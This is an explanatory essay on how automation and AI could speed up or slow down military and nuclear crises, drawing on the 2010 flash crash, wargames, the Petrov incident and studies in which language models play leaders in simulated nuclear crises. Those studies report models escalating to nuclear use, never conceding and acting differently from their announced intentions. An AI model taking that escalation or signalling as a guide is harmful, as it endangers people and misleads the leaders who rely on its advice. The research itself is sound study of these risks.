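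- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The fall in the futures ended, and prices recovered.

A sale of this size normally took hours, but this one took 20 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000.

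The causes are disputed. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), released that September by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts the large sale at the start of the chain of events. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market that day with large orders he meant to cancel. But he had reportedly switched his program off during the steepest part of the fall, and he went on using such methods for years afterwards.

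Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared transaction records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This weakens the idea that machines drove one another to increasingly extreme behaviour. But it offers little reassurance about weapons, because software that had behaved acceptably in every exercise could follow the same rules in a crisis and help cause a disaster.

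Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, suffered a simpler failure on 1 August 2012 (SEC 2013; *Army of None* gives 31 July). Its new software did not register that its orders had gone through, so it kept sending them, and the firm had no switch to turn the program off. In 45 minutes, according to Scharre, Knight made 4 million trades and lost $460 million, more than its $365 million in assets. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges that its safeguards were inadequate.

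A flash war would resemble the 2010 crash more closely than Knight's failure. Knight's failure was like a runaway weapon, because the firm could have stopped it with a working off switch. In the 2010 crash, no single firm controlled the whole sequence, and the halt worked because it applied to every trader at once.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

In April 2011 two booksellers' programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more so that it could buy a copy and still make a profit if someone ordered one.

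Each full cycle multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book would double in price about every three days, pass $1,000 after ten cycles and pass $23 million after 52. The price keeps rising only if the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 0.99, the product would have been about 0.988, and the price would have fallen to about $54 over the same period.

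The price kept rising because nobody checked the listing. This loop was slow enough that someone who looked after a week would have caught the price at about $500.

Roughly the same reasoning applies to the 2010 selling program. It sold 9 percent of recent trading volume, so its own sales would speed it up only if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading (0.09 × 11.1 = 1). High-frequency traders could generate that much by passing the same contracts back and forth.

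Suppose that one military answers every attack with *a* times the force it received, and its enemy answers with *b* times. Each round then multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. If the first side returns 1.5 times what it receives, the second can still make the exchange die down by returning less than two-thirds of what it receives. Even strict proportionality may not be safe. If both sides intend to answer one for one, but each overestimates the attacks it suffers by 20 percent, the force grows by a factor of 1.44 per round and is 38 times as great after ten rounds.

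In this model, an exchange needs a first attack to start, and a false alarm can cause one. Scharre suggests that countries agree on simple rules for robotic vehicles, such as holding fire unless fired upon and keeping return fire limited and proportionate. The first rule would prevent some exchanges, but not one that began with a false sensor reading. A fixed limit on return fire would stop the growth even if the product were above 1. Nobody can say how many destroyed drones equal one sunken ship, so real retaliation is less regular than in this model.

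### Weapon speed and decision speed

Bradford Tousley, then a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for military automation. But he was not worried about a flash war, because trades take a tiny fraction of a second and weapons have to cross physical space. His example was a hypersonic missile that travels 700 miles in 20 minutes. That is 2,100 miles per hour, which is below hypersonic speed. A missile at five times the speed of sound, the hypersonic threshold, would take 11 to 13 minutes, but that still leaves time for a person to act.

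This objection is strong if each side waits for an attack to land before it replies, but much weaker if the software reacts as soon as it detects a launch. Suppose two forces have 100 missiles each and fire two for every incoming missile. The first seven salvos would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 missiles, and the eighth would use one side's last 58. The table shows how long after the first shot the eighth salvo would leave, if missiles fly at 300 metres per second and software needs two seconds to detect a launch and fire. These numbers are invented for illustration.

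| Distance between the forces | Each side replies when missiles land | Each side replies when it detects a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 39 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 1 km | 23 seconds | 14 seconds |

At 100 km, flight time gives commanders more than half an hour to intervene, but only if their rules make the software wait or if they can abort missiles in flight. Otherwise both sides could commit most of their missiles before the first one landed. At 1 km, people have almost no chance to intervene, with or without these measures. The exchange ends when one side runs out of missiles, but by then the other has fired 85 of its 100.

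Leaders can also choose not to escalate. Scharre lists several cases in which one country shot down another's drone without causing a larger conflict. Syria shot down an American drone in 2015, and Turkey shot down one presumed to be Russian a few months later. He thinks the restraint may be partly because nobody disputed whose airspace the drones had entered. The Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, could be different. After a Chinese drone flew over them in 2013, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would consider an attack on its drones an act of war. These cases show that governments can tolerate the loss of a drone, but they are weak evidence about automated exchanges, because people had time to decide what to do after each incident.

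The clearest difference between war and trading is that war has no outside authority to step in. After the 2010 crash, the SEC added circuit breakers for individual stocks. Trading in a stock stops for five minutes if its price stays for more than 15 seconds outside a band based on its average over the previous five minutes. On one day in August 2015, circuit breakers tripped more than 1,200 times. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled tens of thousands of trades at absurd prices.

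A military could build a pause into its own software, but the pause would leave it exposed if its enemy kept firing. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among leading states to limit encounters between swarms, but thought it unlikely because the states would have to give up too much military capability.

### Automatic retaliation in cyberspace

Tousley made an exception for cyber and electronic warfare, where he thought a bad event could happen within milliseconds. Defenders have good reasons to automate. In 2015 Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told the Senate that the Pentagon had 15,000 separate networks and that fixing their weaknesses by hand took months. He wanted that work done without humans in the loop. Software that repairs its owner's network gives an enemy nothing to retaliate against. The risk of escalation comes from automated "hacking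 back", in which software counterattacks the computers that an attack seems to come from.

The computers used in a cyberattack often belong to someone other than the attacker. During the 2007 attacks on Estonia, hackers used over a million hijacked machines around the world to overload Estonian websites. If Estonia had retaliated automatically against every source, it would have attacked computers in many countries that had no part in the dispute. An automated cyber exchange could therefore spread to new parties as well as escalate between the original two.

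Speed in cyberspace also has limits. A counterattack needs a weakness to exploit, and skilled teams may spend months preparing the attack. Stuxnet, the malicious program that apparently damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably took such an effort. But preparation can be automated too. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a DARPA contest in which machines found and exploited weaknesses in one another's software and repaired their own without human help.

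When the FBI dismantled a criminal network called Coreflood, it automatically sent the infected computers a command to stop, but people had decided to act. In 2018, Scharre knew of no public example of software hacking back without a human decision. He added that secrecy makes it hard to be sure this has never happened.

### RAND's wargame

A small, fast exchange can start a war. The researcher Heather Roff told Scharre that she worried less about individual weapons than about networks of them. If India and Pakistan both had autonomous border patrols that were allowed to defend themselves and were linked to other systems, a clash could escalate very quickly. The machines might finish the local fight in seconds, and leaders would then have days to decide how to retaliate for the deaths. On this view, Tousley could be right about the speed of a large war and still underestimate the chance that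 automation would start one.

The American research organisation RAND explored this possibility in a wargame, which Yuna Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting killed people, and she said "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

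In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This suggests that governments might hand over more control to machines during a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

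This is weak evidence about how likely a flash war is. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. A wargame has no real autonomous weapons, so people must decide how the machines behave. One game also cannot separate the effect of machine speed from the effects of the scenario and the players. To do that, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times, with and without automatic responses. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* shows that randomised wargames are feasible. It describes a set of games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience, although these games varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, not the speed of the rival's weapons.

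None of these works documents a real flash war. The Zaporizhzhia strike was not one either, because no automated force on the other side responded. In September 2026 researchers were still studying AI escalation through games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They concluded that nobody knows what causes AI escalation.

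A flash war might not require autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. In it, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The leaders authorise the strikes themselves, and afterwards even they are not sure what caused the war.

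## Does AI shorten or lengthen the time leaders have in a crisis?

Automation can affect a crisis even when people make every decision to fire. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

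He later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also had reasons to doubt the warning. A real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames.

The Petrov case is good evidence that a person can add slack by doubting a machine, but much weaker evidence about how close the world came to war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine, but nobody can know that. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the senior officers who received his report might have waited for the radars or wondered about the small number of missiles. But Soviet leaders feared an American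 first strike that year, and a report of an attack would have matched what they already believed.

### A time budget

If leaders believe they must respond before enemy missiles land, a subtraction gives the time they have:

decision time = missile flight time − time to detect and assess the attack − time to send and carry out orders

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning staff need 8 minutes to detect and assess it, and orders take 7 minutes. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to 3 minutes, they have 20. The table adds a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, perhaps from a submarine. The numbers are all illustrative.

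| Flight time | Decision time with an 8-minute assessment | Decision time with a 3-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |

Faster assessment adds five minutes in both rows, but it matters most in the lower one, where leaders would otherwise have no time. An enemy can easily cancel this gain, because moving from the upper row to the lower one takes away 15 minutes, three times what the software saved.

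Automation can also shorten the last item in the budget. Horowitz and his co-authors cite reports from the 1990s that Russia and the United States could each retarget their entire missile force in 10 seconds. The time saved goes to the leaders, but fewer steps remain at which somebody could catch a mistaken order. A system can therefore give leaders more time to decide and still become more tightly coupled after they do.

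The formula applies only if leaders feel bound by the deadline. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait to see whether the missiles land before deciding what to do.

### How AI could remove slack

A country that automates alone may gain time to think, but if its rival automates as well, each has to act sooner because the other can. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this a "premium on haste". Former US deputy defense secretary Bob Work expected algorithms to push combat to "machine speed", and some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting outpaces human decision-making. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has also warned that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but can also lose faster.

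A government that expects to lose quickly may worry that it will never get to use its nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues write that such a government might raise alert levels, automate more of the launch process, let field commanders fire without further orders, or plan to strike first. AI surveillance could have the same effect if leaders came to believe, even wrongly, that an enemy could track their mobile missiles and submarines. These choices all damage crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a confrontation has a reason to strike first or in haste.

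Time also does little to help a leader who has no reason to doubt the information. Around 1980 the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' fears, so the program's results reinforced those fears. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust its numbers. A modern AI summary could similarly mislead leaders by leaving out doubts expressed in the underlying reports.

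Experiments support part of this concern. Horowitz cites work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They showed this automation bias even though the aid only gave advice. But the participants were not heads of government, and a president would usually have several advisers who might object.

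### How AI could add slack

The opposing argument is that AI could give leaders more time. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders can use the saved minutes to deliberate instead of making a snap judgement. Software could also combine data from many sensors to show that no attack is under way, which would calm a leader who might otherwise assume the worst. A rival who knew about this software would have less hope of achieving surprise.

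Better displays could also help. Oko's sensors had detected a flash, but Petrov's screen showed "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system should display what it measured, even though the operator must then interpret it. Interpreting the measurement uses some of the time available for a decision, but it gives the operator a chance to doubt the warning.

Fewer false alarms would be a benefit, but each remaining alarm would be more believable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and a system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9 percent would be real. Staff would have less practice at dismissing false alarms, even though more than 90 percent of alarms would still be false.

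Nobody can measure these rates well for a nuclear attack, because there are no examples to learn from. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. Good peacetime performance would show that the software rarely raises false alarms on quiet days, but not how it behaves in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces. According to Horowitz and colleagues, US officials worry most about a false warning of attack, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real one. If each country tuned the same software to its officials' preference, China's version would produce more false alarms.

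The strongest reason not to worry is that retaliatory forces are hard to destroy. To attack a missile submarine, a navy has to find it, identify it, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and slow communications. A first strike would have to do this to every submarine at almost the same time, since a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. Mobile missiles on land can move while the attacker's weapons are on their way. AI improves some of these steps, but faster algorithms don't remove physical limits such as a drone's battery capacity.

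Horowitz adds that militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Robin Rand, the general in charge of US bombers, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" for the new B-21. Russia is the main exception. Its Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with a reported top speed of 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. That would give leaders time to negotiate, but if Russia could not recall the weapon, a nuclear strike could still be on its way after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

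### Threats to delegate

The Soviet Union may have used automation to give its leaders more time. According to former Soviet officers, once a system called Perimeter was activated in a crisis, it would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions and check whether the General Staff was still in contact. If no order to halt came within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service.

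Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly deter Washington. By these accounts, it was meant to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. If retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they did not have to launch on an ambiguous warning. Perimeter loosened the coupling between a warning and a launch, but tightened it after an explosion. An accidental detonation combined with a communications failure might have left the decision to launch to a few officers underground.

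Governments could also automate weapons publicly to make a threat more convincing. Horowitz illustrates this by imagining the 1962 US blockade of Cuba enforced by autonomous ships. If the ships would fire on any vessel that crossed the line, and President Kennedy could not stop them, a Soviet captain could no longer hope that the Americans would change their minds at the last minute. But the threat would deter only if Moscow believed it, and nobody can see a ship's software from outside. The 2019 paper compares this with the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A government that delegates the decision to fire but cannot prove it is like a driver who removes the wheel without the other driver seeing. Its rival may not back down, and by then neither side can avoid a clash.

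### Trust in the machine and in the missiles

Horowitz argues in his 2026 article that the optimists and the pessimists may both be right, at different stages in a technology's life. At first, people expect too much of it and stop looking for its errors. After some accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

These stages would affect leaders' time differently. An overconfident government would act quickly on a false warning. A distrustful one might ignore a correct message that no attack was coming, or spend the minutes AI saved checking everything by hand. Horowitz compares this "trust gap" to Union generals' preference for muzzle-loading rifles over better breech-loaders in the US Civil War. He concedes that a little too much doubt could be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

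The other half of his theory is that the surer a government is of its ability to retaliate, the less it gains from risky automation. By this reasoning, the United States should be cautious, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted. Autocrats have a further motive to automate, because a machine cannot refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz also allows for Perrow's view that complex, tightly coupled systems will fail whatever their operators do, in which case adding AI to nuclear forces is dangerous even with good training.

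Horowitz admits that even weak empirical claims about any of this are hard to make, since militaries have only begun to use AI in this area. His curve of rising and falling trust illustrates his idea and isn't based on data, and it doesn't show how long the dangerous first stage lasts. Training may shorten that stage, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI were the most overconfident. But officers can learn a system's limits only if it stays roughly the same, and developers keep replacing their models. The claim about retaliation cannot be proved wrong if outsiders judge how insecure a government feels by the risks it takes, as they often do. A fair test would need separate evidence of what leaders believed about their forces before they chose to automate.

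### Crises played by language models

Researchers have begun to test what AI would advise by having language models play the leaders in simulated crises. The most detailed of these simulations is in *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

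Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes limited to the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The 95 percent figure may be too high because it counts every action at or above a certain rung of his escalation ladder. Strategic threats rank above tactical use on that ladder, so they are counted even if the player fires nothing. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

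Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation's accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. The simulation thus reproduced a danger familiar from Sagan's near misses, in which an accident during a crisis looks like a deliberate attack.

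Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it lost every match against the other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won 75 percent and reached that level every time. This resembles the fear of losing weapons before one can use them. But Payne's deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. They were also counted in turns, not minutes, with no time limit on the models' reasoning, so the games test what models choose rather than whether AI speeds up a crisis.

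Older models escalated less by this measure, though in a different game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, each running eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled, and 0.21 percent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear action about 7 percent of the time.

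*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, although nuclear threats made up as much as 22 percent of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because a game gives many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so if each of the two players had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use on every turn, about 48 percent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's scoring, which rewarded winning, and from each player's escalation provoking the other.

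The most practical finding for a leader with 15 minutes may be that the models' answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who saw only one run would not know this. Running the question several times would take very little time and reveal the disagreement, which a summary could then report. Repetition would not catch a model that was consistently wrong, and the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

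### What militaries do now, and what they have promised

Military AI so far mostly speeds up the analysis that comes before a decision. The Pentagon's Project Maven began by helping analysts monitor drone video, and its software can pick out potential targets in the images. In 2023 the Pentagon tested five language models for planning in a simulated conflict. Such tools help a commander in a conventional war assess the situation faster. Whether this gives a president more time depends on how the commander uses the time saved, because a force that finds targets faster can also strike faster and give its enemy less time to respond.

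Governments have been more careful about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Horowitz names only the United States, China, Britain and France. He cites a paper the three Western powers submitted to a 2022 treaty conference and a November 2024 agreement between presidents Biden and Xi.

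These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they still allow software to write the summary, rank the options or determine which alarm reaches the president. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further and promised a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Petrov was in the loop in this sense, and his presence helped because he was willing to disbelieve the screen. No pledge can guarantee that a person in his position will do the same.

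### Measures that restore slack

A limit on delegation is the simplest measure to state. Horowitz suggests that countries could use AI to recognise missile launches and still agree that only people may order a nuclear strike. The states with the most reason to automate would be the least likely to sign, because they fear an attack would kill their leaders first. Other governments could not inspect the software, so a secret system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter would be hard to detect.

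Hotlines, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, help if a leader can explain an accident before the other side responds and the other side believes the explanation, but they don't lengthen a missile's flight time. Explaining an accident is difficult when software is involved, because a government may not know for hours why its own drone fired. Horowitz therefore proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The two sides would tell each other about the systems they deploy and discuss accidents regularly. He expects it to work best in peacetime, and notes that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

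An agreed delay would work like the circuit breakers on a stock exchange, but it has to be shorter than the time leaders have to decide. A country with 20 minutes to decide could promise to wait ten before responding to a warning. If a country with only five minutes made the same promise, the missiles would land before it could retaliate. Delays are therefore easier to accept in conventional clashes, where a government risks a ship or a few drones rather than its whole deterrent.

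Distance may be better to negotiate. If two countries agreed to keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and this raised the shortest flight time from 15 minutes to 30, each would gain 15 minutes without having to trust the other's software. But submarines are built to be hard to find, so neither country could easily check that the other was complying. A country can make its own retaliatory forces harder to destroy without anyone's agreement, and its leaders can then wait until after the missiles land to decide how to respond.
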